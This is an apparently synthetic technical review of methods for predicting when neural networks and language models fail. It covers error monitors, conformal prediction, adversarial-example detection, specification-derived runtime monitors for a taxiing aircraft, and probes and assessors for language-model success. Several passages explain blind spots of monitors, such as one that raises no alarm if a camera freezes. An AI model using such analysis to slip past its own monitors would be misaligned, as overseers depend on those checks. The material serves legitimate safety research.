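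On images, SelfChecker is the most accurate of the three, with an MCC of 0.69, compared with 0.22 for DeepInfer after the correction. Prophecy depends heavily on the data it learns its rules from. The network made few errors on its training images, so the decision trees had few examples of failure and caught fewer than one error in ten. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, Prophecy caught nearly three quarters of the errors, but its false alarms rose from 1% to 19%. Its corrected MCC rose from 0.20 to 0.47.

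SelfChecker's accuracy takes a lot of time and memory. It took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory to analyse the CIFAR-10 network, then 23 minutes to check 10,000 images. Prophecy took two minutes for the analysis and 26 seconds for the checks. The image results come from a single network that is wrong on a fifth of its inputs. If a network were wrong on 1% of its inputs, about 20% of SelfChecker's alarms would be correct, assuming the rates in the table stayed the same.

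### Comparison with plain confidence scores

The obvious baseline is the standard confidence score, a classifier's highest class probability. Ahmed and colleagues reject it because these probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so predictions made with 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time. Pinconschi and colleagues likewise cite earlier work that found such scores unreliable. Both studies compare the specialised tools only with each other.

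A poorly calibrated confidence score can still detect errors if it ranks them below correct predictions. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong, and it is wrong on a fifth of its inputs. Its confidence is much too high on average, but a threshold of 97% separates all the errors from all the correct predictions.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested how well different scores predict when image classifiers will fail. They observed that four research communities were working on this problem with separate benchmarks, and compared methods from all four. One method trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the true class. Another runs the classifier 50 times with some of its neurons randomly switched off and uses the variation in its outputs. Using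 the classifier's highest class probability as the score, which needs no additional training, worked best overall.

Their measure averages the error rate among the accepted predictions over all possible thresholds. For example, if two of ten predictions are wrong and those two have the lowest confidence, the error rate stays at zero until the threshold is low enough to accept the ninth prediction, and the average over the ten thresholds is 3%. If the two errors have the highest confidence, the average is 49%. A random order gives about 20%.

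This measure also accounts for the classifier's accuracy, which recall alone does not. Some monitoring methods change how the classifier learns and can make it less accurate. If one system makes 100 errors and catches 60, while another makes 200 and catches 140, the second has higher recall but misses 60 errors, compared with 40 for the first. Jaeger and colleagues argue that users care about these silent failures, so a benchmark should score the classifier and its monitor together.

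They make a similar objection to monitors that look for unusual inputs. Researchers usually test these monitors on whether they recognise inputs from a different dataset, regardless of whether the classifier gets those inputs wrong. A classifier that tells apes from bears may correctly label an ape of an unfamiliar breed, in which case an alarm would be false. The monitor also gets credit for accepting a familiar-looking picture that the classifier gets wrong.

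These results do not show that the class probability would beat SelfChecker on CIFAR-10 or Prophecy on the bank data. But the class probability requires no extra computation, so a more complicated monitor should at least have to improve on it. The margin's success in the X-ray study also supports this requirement.

### What selective and conformal prediction guarantee

We can use labelled calibration inputs to estimate an error rate, which a confidence score does not provide by itself. In selective prediction, the system answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is fixed in advance, and the system answers on 1,000 calibration inputs and gets ten wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, and we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate among inputs it answers is at most about 1.7%. If the designer tries many thresholds on the same data and keeps the best, the calculation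 needs a correction for the search, as it did for rules learned from tests.

Conformal prediction accepts every input but may return several possible answers. In a common version, each calibration input gets a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A high score means that the model did badly. With n calibration inputs and a permitted miss rate of α, the method sorts the scores and takes q, the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input x, it returns every class whose score is no higher than q:

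C(x) = { y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q }

The set contains the correct class with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted miss rate. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This holds however poor the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets.

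The guarantee holds on average over all inputs. An overall miss rate of 10% could mean 5% for 90% of patients and 55% for the other 10%. The guarantee therefore does not identify a region in which the component fails, and it provides little information about any particular patient.

A guarantee on the overall miss rate does not limit the error rate among cases where the model gives a single answer. Suppose a diabetes model returns "yes or no" for half of its patients and a single answer for the rest. "Yes or no" is never wrong, so all of the misses fall on patients who received a single answer. If the overall miss rate is 10%, one in five of the single answers is wrong. Someone who plans to act only on single answers needs the selective guarantee, which applies to just those cases.

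### When the inputs change

Both guarantees require the calibration inputs and the new inputs to come from the same distribution. The simplest violation is a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose the component has an error rate of 1% on easy accepted inputs and 8% on hard ones. If one in ten is hard, the overall error rate is 1.7%. At a hospital where half are hard, it is 4.5%, even though the component, the threshold and the error rate for each kind of case are unchanged. If the designer knows the new mix, giving the hard calibration cases more weight corrects the estimate.

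Reweighting does not help if the same input now leads to a different error rate, for example because the new hospital defines a disease differently. It also fails for inputs from a class that is not among the model's labels. A conformal set cannot contain the right answer for these inputs, so if they make up 5% of the total, a 90% guarantee for the others falls to about 86% overall.

Jaeger and colleagues included changes of this kind in their comparison because most benchmarks for error detection had left them out. They used 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. Corruptions and unfamiliar varieties leave the correct label unchanged, but every prediction on an input from a new class is wrong.

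Monitors built from neuron values have the same weakness. Pinconschi and colleagues note that these tools apply mainly to inputs that follow the distribution of the training data, because they learned what normal behaviour looks like from that data. Their study also shows how much the base rate of errors can change. Each of its nine loan networks was 99% accurate on the test data in DeepInfer's package and 67% accurate on the data that the team prepared from the original source. If an alarm caught 60% of errors and flagged 2% of correct predictions on both sets, its precision would be 23% on the first and 94% on the second.

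The error rate above a given threshold may well change at a new site. For one of the two models in the X-ray study, even the flags with the largest margins were often wrong in Hanoi, so a threshold chosen at the original hospital would not have caught these errors. The reliable remedy is to label a sample of inputs from the new site and recalibrate. If 299 randomly chosen accepted inputs contain no errors, the error rate among accepted inputs is at most 1%, with 95% confidence, for as long as the site's inputs stay the same.

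## What can be inferred when no one has specified correct behaviour?

For many networks, such as the X-ray classifier, nobody can write "the output is correct" as a formula. Correctness is defined only for inputs that someone has labelled. Gopinath and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that developers of most safety-critical software, by contrast, start from written requirements. Without such requirements, a method that infers failure conditions must get its standard of correctness from another source.

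### Reversing the flagged answers

An exact failure condition for a network that outputs yes or no is true for every input the network gets wrong and false for all others. Reversing the network's output only where the condition is true would give a perfect classifier. Finding the exact condition is therefore as hard as solving the task.

With ten classes, knowing that an answer is wrong still leaves nine possibilities. But a method that worked for any model would also work for one that outputs "3" for every image, which fails exactly when the image does not show a 3. Running the method on ten such models, one for each digit, would again give a perfect classifier.

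The argument also limits imperfect alarms. If an alarm flags N answers of a two-class network and a share p of them are wrong, reversing them all changes the number of errors by

N(1 − 2p)

If an alarm on a yes-or-no classifier is right more than 50% of the time, reversing the flagged answers makes the classifier more accurate. A network that already makes the best possible use of its input therefore has no region of inputs with an error rate above 50%, and no condition on the input is sufficient for it to fail. In the corrected comparison on tabular data, which covered 29 yes-or-no networks, 48.6% of Prophecy's alarms were right, so reversing the flagged answers would have made the networks slightly less accurate overall.

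A high-precision alarm therefore needs information that the network's answer does not already reflect. This can come from new labels, another sensor, a written specification or, as in SelfChecker, the network's own inner layers.

### What the argument leaves open

Useful failure conditions are usually approximate. Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 scans, and an alarm flags 1,000 scans that include 300 of those errors. Reversing the flagged answers would correct 300 errors and create 700 new ones. But sending the flagged scans to a radiologist would catch 60% of the errors for a tenth of the work of reading them all. The alarm only has to find a group of scans with a higher error rate than usual, which is much easier than determining the right answers.

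The argument also does not apply to a proof that a region contains no failures, because such a proof changes none of the component's answers there. A condition that is sufficient for failure does provide the right answers, but only for inputs that meet the condition.

Extra labels provide another way around the flipping argument. A hospital that has labelled 1,000 of its own images has information that the supplier did not have during training. It could use the labels to build an alarm or to retrain the network, and the flipping argument gives no general reason to prefer the alarm. In practice, the hospital may choose the alarm because it cannot change the network or wants a person to decide the doubtful cases.

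Accuracy is also not always the goal. In the X-ray study, 56.6% of one classifier's flags in Hanoi were wrong. Reversing every flag would make the answers on those images more accurate but would discard every disease the classifier had correctly found.

### Detecting altered inputs

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting adversarial examples is closer in difficulty to classifying them than it may appear, given that a detector can reject an altered input without naming its class. His detector is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust on a clean input x up to distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either rejects it or gives it the class of x.

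Such a detector can be converted into an ordinary classifier that is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use the class of that one.

Suppose two clean inputs of different classes lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and the detector accepts only inputs within 1 of either. The detector is then robust up to a distance of 8. If an attacker moves the first input from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it. The search covers 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, and returns the right class.

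The search always finds an input, because the clean input is itself within ε/2 of the altered one. Any input it finds lies within ε of the clean input, where the detector correctly classifies everything it accepts. The same principle explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting any input if the classifier assigns a different class to some point within ε/2 of it. This detector may reject clean inputs near a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean inputs can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

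Searching the neighbourhood of an input is far too slow for a real network, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr therefore uses the conversion to judge whether a claim is plausible. Suppose a detector for the CIFAR-10 photographs claims 90% robust accuracy against an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. This implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 steps, but the best known classifier trained without external data reached about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he tested this way, 12 had claimed results that implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Attack studies from 2017 and 2020, the second co-written by Tramèr, had already broken many of these detectors. Claims backed by proofs were more plausible. The provable error of one certified detector was within three percentage points of what the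 conversion gives for the best certified classifier.

The test depends on the premise that data limits robustness more than computation does. If someone found a way to achieve robustness through a very slow search, the classifiers the theorem implies would be less surprising. The theorem also concerns the worst alteration within a given distance, so it does not rule out an alarm that catches 64% of a network's ordinary errors, as SelfChecker did.

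### Substitutes for a specification

Researchers who can't write "the output is correct" as a formula usually check a substitute that they can write. The table lists five substitutes and gives an example of a failure that each one misses.

| Substitute | What one checks | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | small changes to the input leave the class unchanged | a missed edema on an X-ray, where every slightly altered copy also gets "no edema" |
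| Confidence | the output lies in a chosen interval, such as 0.95 or above | a wrong answer with a score of 0.99 |
| Fixed class | the network predicts 5 throughout a region | an image of a 3 inside the region |
| Agreement | two models give the same answer | an error that both models make |
| Mined rules | the input follows a pattern found in the model | an error that follows the pattern |

Stability proofs are the most common, but they would all succeed for a network that gives every patient the same answer. Stability can also be the wrong requirement. If a bank's policy changes at a certain income, a correct model must change its answer there too.

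Instability is more informative because it can prove that a failure exists. If two images differ so little that they must show the same thing, and the network puts them in different classes, at least one of the answers is wrong. Libra's fairness check works the same way. If two applicants who differ only in age get different decisions, the network has treated one of them wrongly. Neither check shows which of the two inputs the network got wrong.

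Confidence checks, including DeepInfer's requirement of an output of at least 0.95, accept every confident error.

Comparing two models' answers misses inputs on which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two yes-or-no models are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and both are wrong on 6%. They disagree on 8% of inputs, and each model is the wrong one on half of these. Flagging disagreements therefore catches 40% of the first model's errors, with a precision of 50%. The precision is 50% for any two such models with equal error rates, so reversing the first model's flagged answers would not improve its accuracy. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only 1% of inputs, and disagreement would catch 90% of the first model's errors. Models trained on the same images tend to catch fewer of each other's errors than this, because any kind of image missing from the data is missing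 for both.

Rules mined from a model describe what the model does, including its errors. In their 2019 study, Gopinath and colleagues took a handwritten 1 that their network read as a 2. They extracted the on/off pattern of the network's neurons for that image and computed a box of pixel ranges inside the region of inputs that share the pattern. They could then draw many new images from the box that the network misread in the same way. The rule that every image in this box is read as a 2 is true of the network, but using it as a specification would mean accepting the error as correct behaviour.

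The same box can serve as a failure condition if a person judges that all the images in it show a 1. The pattern guarantees the answer 2, so every input in the box then fails. That judgement supplies the missing specification for one small region. The researchers also compared the box with boxes around similar, correctly classified images, and marked the pixels whose ranges did not overlap as a clue to the cause.

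Some later uses of Prophecy nearly make the model's own behaviour the standard of correctness. In their 2025 paper, Gopinath and colleagues describe the rules as likely specifications of the model. They list applications that use the rules to label new test images automatically and to guess the right class of an input that an attacker has tampered with. Prophecy does use labels when it learns rules from correctly classified examples. But if a new image of a 3 satisfies the rule for 5, the automatic label will be "5", and a test that relies on it will record the network's error as a pass.

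### Written specifications contain errors too

ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system, is one of the few networks in this field with written requirements. In the 2019 study, Gopinath and colleagues used rules at an inner layer to prove three ACAS Xu properties faster. A later version of the paper opens with an erratum that corrects the definitions of all three. Its wording suggests that the errors were in the printed definitions and not in the proofs. Anyone who relied on the first version would still have believed that the network had a property nobody had checked.

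The corrected version still contains an error, because one condition requires an angle to be both at least −0.314 and at most −3.14, which is impossible. If no input can meet a property's precondition, the property is true of every network, even one with random weights, and a verifier will prove it immediately. The experiments must have used different limits, because the researchers counted 195, 7,618 and 441 known inputs that met the three preconditions respectively and received the advisory "clear of conflict". The two limits were most likely swapped in print.

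Asking the verifier for one input that meets the precondition quickly exposes this kind of mistake. A specification that is too strict or too lax is harder to notice. The autopilot requirement's missing throttle condition was found only because a rule learner collected the requirement's "failures" and someone compared them with the aircraft's handbook.

### Deriving the requirement from the system

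People often know what a whole system must not do even when they can't define the correct output of its learned component. For example, they can require an aircraft to stay on the taxiway without specifying the correct reading of each camera image. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use such a requirement to calculate what a perception network must output.

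They divide the system into two parts. M₁ contains the controller and the physical behaviour of the aircraft, which engineers can model. M₂ contains the camera and the network, which they can't model precisely. The method looks for an assumption A about the network's outputs that supports the following reasoning:

- If A holds, M₁ meets the safety requirement.
- M₂ satisfies A.
- Therefore the whole system meets the safety requirement.

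Many assumptions about M₂ would guarantee that the system is safe, including one so strict that no network could satisfy it. The method computes the weakest such assumption, A, which M₂ satisfies exactly when the whole system is safe. The system therefore fails if and only if M₂ violates A, provided the model of M₁ is correct.

To find A, the tool first combines the model of M₁ with an error state that stands for any breach of the requirement. It lets the network's estimates take any value. Then it works backwards from the error state. If the system can reach an error from an earlier state without any further estimate from the network, the tool marks that state as an error too, because the network can no longer prevent the breach. The tool repeats this until every remaining path to an error passes through an estimate, then forbids those estimates. The result is a small machine that reads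 the sequence of estimates and specifies which ones are acceptable next.

### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

The case study concerns TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees it has turned away from it. A controller uses both numbers to steer. An industrial partner supplied two requirements: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

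In the simplest model, the aircraft is in the left, centre or right part of the taxiway and faces left, straight ahead or right. This gives nine possible estimates. The controller has only three commands, so several estimates lead to the same command. With perfect estimates, the model never breaks a requirement.

For each true position, the researchers extract a local specification, which lists the estimates that do not lead to an error. If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right and has turned more than 11.66 degrees to the right, it must turn left. Three estimates produce that command, and the network may return any of them. For example, it may place the aircraft in the centre, as long as it reports the turn to the right.

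Păsăreanu and colleagues also ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and recorded how often each true position led to each estimate. The table combines their published probabilities with the local specifications. Like their model, it treats errors in position and heading as independent.

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Estimate exactly right | Local specification met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | all three | 65% | 100% |
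| Centre, facing left | straight, right | 92% | 99.8% |
| Centre, facing right | straight, left | 50% | 90% |
| Left, straight | straight, right | 22% | 99% |
| Left, facing left | right | 31% | 97% |
| Right, straight | straight, left | 41% | 88% |
| Right, facing right | left | 31% | 74% |

When the aircraft is on the left and facing straight ahead, the network's estimate is wrong on almost four images in five, but only about one estimate in 70 causes an immediate violation. This position would be the worst of the seven by test accuracy, but under the local specifications the worst is on the other side of the taxiway, where a quarter of the estimates are dangerous.

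Local specifications also give test engineers a postcondition they can apply to any image whose true position they know. They could then use the methods that learn rules from failing tests to look for images that violate it, such as those taken in low sun. This approach still needs labels, since the true positions have to come from a simulator or from measurements. But a position is easier to measure than the correctness of a steering decision, and harmless errors no longer count as failures.

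### What the monitor actually follows

The researchers also compute an assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, so that it can run as a monitor on an aircraft that has no other source for its position. For the simple model, this assumption has seven states. With 101 positions across the taxiway instead of three, the network has 303 possible outputs and the model of M₁ has 92,709 states. The assumption for this larger model has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute.

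The model's movement rules explain these sizes. In the printed model, an aircraft reaches the far left only by moving left and the far right only by moving right, so two of the nine combinations never occur. That leaves seven, one for each state of the monitor. With n + 1 positions, the same count gives 3n + 1, which matches all seven sizes in the published results. Tracing the printed monitor confirms that it begins with the known starting position and updates it after each command by the same rules as the model.

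The monitor calculates where the aircraft should be from the commands so far and raises an alarm if the next command would be unsafe there. It never compares an estimate with the real position. If the camera freezes and the network keeps outputting "centre, straight", the monitor raises no alarm, because the model contains no wind or uneven ground, and in it an aircraft that starts straight and never turns stays on the line. On a real taxiway the aircraft would drift, and the monitor would still raise no alarm.

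Adding a gust that can move the aircraft sideways at any step would make the model more realistic. But the monitor could then not work out the position from the commands, and there might be no sequence of estimates that guarantees safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption about estimates alone can be empty in this way. A monitor that also receives the true position from another sensor can be less restrictive.

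The researchers also used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, to find how likely the monitor is to raise an alarm over time for two versions of the network with different accuracy. In both cases the probability of an alarm approaches 1, though much more slowly for the more accurate version. Using the printed probabilities, the average time to the first alarm is about 15 camera readings. In the model, each alarm comes just before a violation that would otherwise be certain, so an aircraft without the monitor would break a requirement after about the same number of readings. This figure is a poor guide to real taxiing, because a single command in the model can move the aircraft a third of the way across the taxiway.

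### What people still have to model by hand

The method calculates the requirement for the network automatically, but only after engineers have modelled the controller, the aircraft's motion, the starting position and the safety limits. The guarantee depends on how they divide continuous positions and angles into bands.

Suppose the aircraft is 7.9 metres to the right of the centre line and has turned 34 degrees to the right. It will cross the 8-metre limit after rolling another 18 centimetres. In the simple model, it is in the band "right, facing right", where a left turn straightens it without moving it sideways. This is safe in the model, but a real aircraft would almost certainly leave the permitted area.

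Finer bands do not necessarily solve the problem. In the printed model, a turn command moves the aircraft by one band. If the finer models follow this rule, the command moves it by about five metres with three bands and by 16 centimetres with 101. At most one of these distances can be right for a given speed and time between commands. The result would be much more convincing if it came from a model that engineers had checked against recorded taxiing.

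The monitor's response also needs to be modelled. In the PRISM version, an alarm ends the run safely, but a real aircraft takes time to brake.

Finally, the two requirements cover only position and angle, so an aircraft that follows the centre line and hits a parked truck still meets both. Requirements for whole systems are usually easier to write than requirements for networks, but they can also be incomplete.

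### Can specifications cover general systems?

The taxiing study covers a narrow task with three commands and two limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier has to prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the taxiing study, M₁ is the world model, the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees are the specification, and the tool that searches for error states is the verifier.

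The world model gets much harder to build as the system's task widens. An X-ray classifier affects patients through doctors' decisions, so deriving its requirement from "no patient comes to harm because of a missed diagnosis" would mean modelling what a doctor does when the classifier fails to flag a disease, and how the disease then develops. For a general assistant, the model would have to cover almost anything a user might do with its answer. If the model leaves something out, the proof remains valid but the guarantee fails, as it would for the aircraft in a gust of wind.

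A model can allow for a range of possibilities, such as any gust up to a certain strength, without predicting exactly what will happen. A proof then covers the whole range. But the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can prove safe, until the only safe action may be to stop. Whether there is a useful middle ground depends on the task. A taxiing aircraft can stop almost anywhere, so the system is still useful with a cautious model, but a medical classifier that withholds its answer may leave a patient without a diagnosis.

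Another approach is to specify only some of the correct behaviour. A developer can forbid an assistant from sending payments that the account holder hasn't approved without having to define a good answer, and ordinary software can check that rule as each payment leaves the system. The rule provides an exact postcondition for only a few actions, so one can infer from it when the assistant will attempt a forbidden payment but not when it will give bad financial advice.

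## Can failures of language models be predicted from their inputs?

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. As with any component that makes random choices, the necessary conditions for failure then differ from the sufficient ones, and for many prompts neither "fails" nor "safe" is a correct label.

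A prompt has a failure rate, the probability that an answer to it is wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the success rate, which is one minus the failure rate, by sampling several answers to each question and counting the correct ones. It uses 50 answers per question from small models and five from a larger one. Five correct answers out of five are weak evidence of a low failure rate, because the true rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. With 50 out of 50, the upper limit is 6%.

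For a language model, a failure condition is a statement such as "prompts of this kind fail at least half the time". Even a perfect condition mispredicts some individual answers. Suppose half of all prompts fail 10% of the time, the rest fail 50% of the time, and an alarm flags exactly the riskier half. The alarm catches 83% of the wrong answers, but only half of its alarms are correct. Researchers usually summarise such predictions by the AUROC, the probability that a random failure gets a higher risk score than a random success, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This alarm reaches 0.74, and no score computed from the prompt alone can do better here.

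If the system always picks the most probable token, each prompt has one answer and the failure set is exact again, but it is still hard to describe. A condition like "x1 > 0.75" isn't useful for tokens, because tokens numbered 500 and 501 may be unrelated. Researchers therefore describe prompts by other features, such as what a question demands, how long a person would need to answer it, or what happens inside the model as it reads the prompt.

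### Predicting success from the question

An assessor is a model trained to predict whether another model will answer a question correctly. *IntroLM* (2026) defines the quantity to estimate as P(ℓ = 1 | x), where x is the prompt and ℓ is 1 if the output meets a criterion such as correctness.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) builds assessors from features that people can read. Its 18 rubrics score a question from 0 to 5 or more on demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. A 19th feature measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and 15 language models answered the same questions. Each model's assessor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, trained to predict the model's success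 from the 19 features.

They compared these assessors with two that work from the question's text. One averages standard word vectors, and the other is a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, retrained for this task. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | 19 demand scores | Word vectors | Retrained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
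| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the demand scores predict failure no better than the retrained model, although training on them takes seconds instead of 300 hours. They have an advantage on new material, where the assessor based on word vectors falls below chance. The demand scores also lose accuracy there, especially for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC drops from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

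Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the same project that followed its publication in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The preprint gives similar numbers for these two models, 0.88 and 0.87, but they are AUROCs on familiar tasks, so the article may have misreported both the metric and the type of task. Even a real accuracy of 88% would need to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting "correct", which is 71% for GPT-4o because it answers 71% of the questions correctly.

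The project also produces failure conditions that people can read. For each demand, Zhou and colleagues find the level at which a model succeeds half the time and call it the model's ability. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, they predict failure because the second demand exceeds the model's ability. This is much easier to use than a list of neuron values, but a model with an ability of 4 still fails half of the questions at that level. The AUROCs in the table come from the random forests, which combine the votes of many trees in a way that has no short description, even though each input has a meaning.

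Even so, a rough description in words of when a model fails could help users, who are poor at predicting this themselves. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Carlini that people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance.

### From old models to new ones

Each of these assessors learned from one model's answers, so a new model has to answer many questions before it can have one. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, reduce this work with item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its basic form, the probability that model m answers question x correctly is

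p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Krumdick and colleagues use a version with several abilities per model. They fitted it to the answers of 55 models, then gave each of ten other models a few questions, choosing each question based on the model's previous answers. After 16 questions, they could predict a model's average score on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with a mean error below 7 percentage points. Their main analysis excludes reasoning models.

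The 112 tasks were new to the tested models, but the other 55 models had already answered the questions, and the method used those answers to get each question's difficulty, δ. A question that no model has attempted has no δ. The headline result also concerns average scores, so a predicted score of 70% on a task does not show which 30% of the questions the model will get wrong.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests how well a model's benchmark scores can be predicted from some of its other scores and the results of older models only. For eight models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, the median error on unseen scores was 6 to 12 points with one known score and 0.5 to 4 points with ten. Older models are therefore a good basis for predicting a new model's overall performance once a few of its results are available, but these forecasts don't identify which prompts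 it will fail on.

### Task length as a failure condition

A much cruder condition uses a single feature, how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, applies it to AI agents that carry out software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts 80%.

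As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, which makes β about 0.86. It then succeeds on 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of hundred-hour tasks. If the curve holds for very short tasks, the model reaches 99% only on those that take a person less than three minutes. A long 50% horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failures on quite short tasks.

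How well "longer than ten hours" works as an alarm depends on the mix of task lengths. Its precision and recall are both 88% if half the tasks take one hour and half take a hundred, but only 64% if half take five hours and half take twenty.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's later estimates are 214 minutes for GPT-5, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. The GPT-5 estimate predates a correction that lowered recent results by up to 20%. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is probably because a model that completes nearly all the tasks fails too few of them to show where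 its success rate falls to 50%. In June, METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust.

This condition is easy to understand, but someone has to estimate how long the task would take a human before the model starts. The curve also describes software tasks, so a legal or medical task of the same length may have a different failure rate. Human difficulty may also become a poorer guide as models improve. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared human difficulty scores for competition maths questions with the difficulty they predicted for the language model. The correlation fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 when they let the model reason for longer.

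### Reading the prediction from activations

A probe is a small predictor trained on a model's activations. Because the model computes activations as it processes the question, a probe can estimate the chance of success before the model generates the first token of its answer.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use about the simplest probe possible. They run a model on trivia questions, average its activations at one layer over the questions it answers correctly, and do the same for those it gets wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction w. With μ as the midpoint between them, a new question with activations h gets the score

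score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

which measures how far the question lies towards the "correct" side. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token. Their baselines were an assessor that sees only the question's text and the confidence that the model states when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models, with the direction and the assessor trained on trivia only.

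| Test questions | Direction | Text assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| School maths problems in words | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

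The text assessor is usually slightly better than the direction on trivia. On the next four datasets, the direction beats both baselines in 22 of 24 comparisons, so it carries over to new kinds of factual question. It fails on maths word problems, which need several steps. Many of the directions learned on other datasets are nearly at right angles to each other, which suggests that they partly reflect the dataset rather than correctness in general.

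The scores behave like a measure of confidence. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" scored lowest, and some of the wrong answers with high scores missed a person's birth year by only one or a few years. The method also gave useful results with only 160 questions. Averaging is far less likely to pick up accidental patterns than choosing thresholds among a quarter of a million neuron values, which is probably why Prophecy's rules for CLIP failed.

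Probes trained on maths questions do work on maths, so the earlier failure there was a failure to transfer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the outcomes of two small maths models and reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.84. They also studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort, and counted a question as solved if the most common of five answers was right.

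| Reasoning effort | Questions solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network | AUROC, word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe predicts failures less accurately as the model improves. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that flags 10% of the solvable questions catches 42% of the failures at low effort and 22% at high effort. Failures are also rarer at high effort, so the share of alarms that are correct falls from 40% to 16%.

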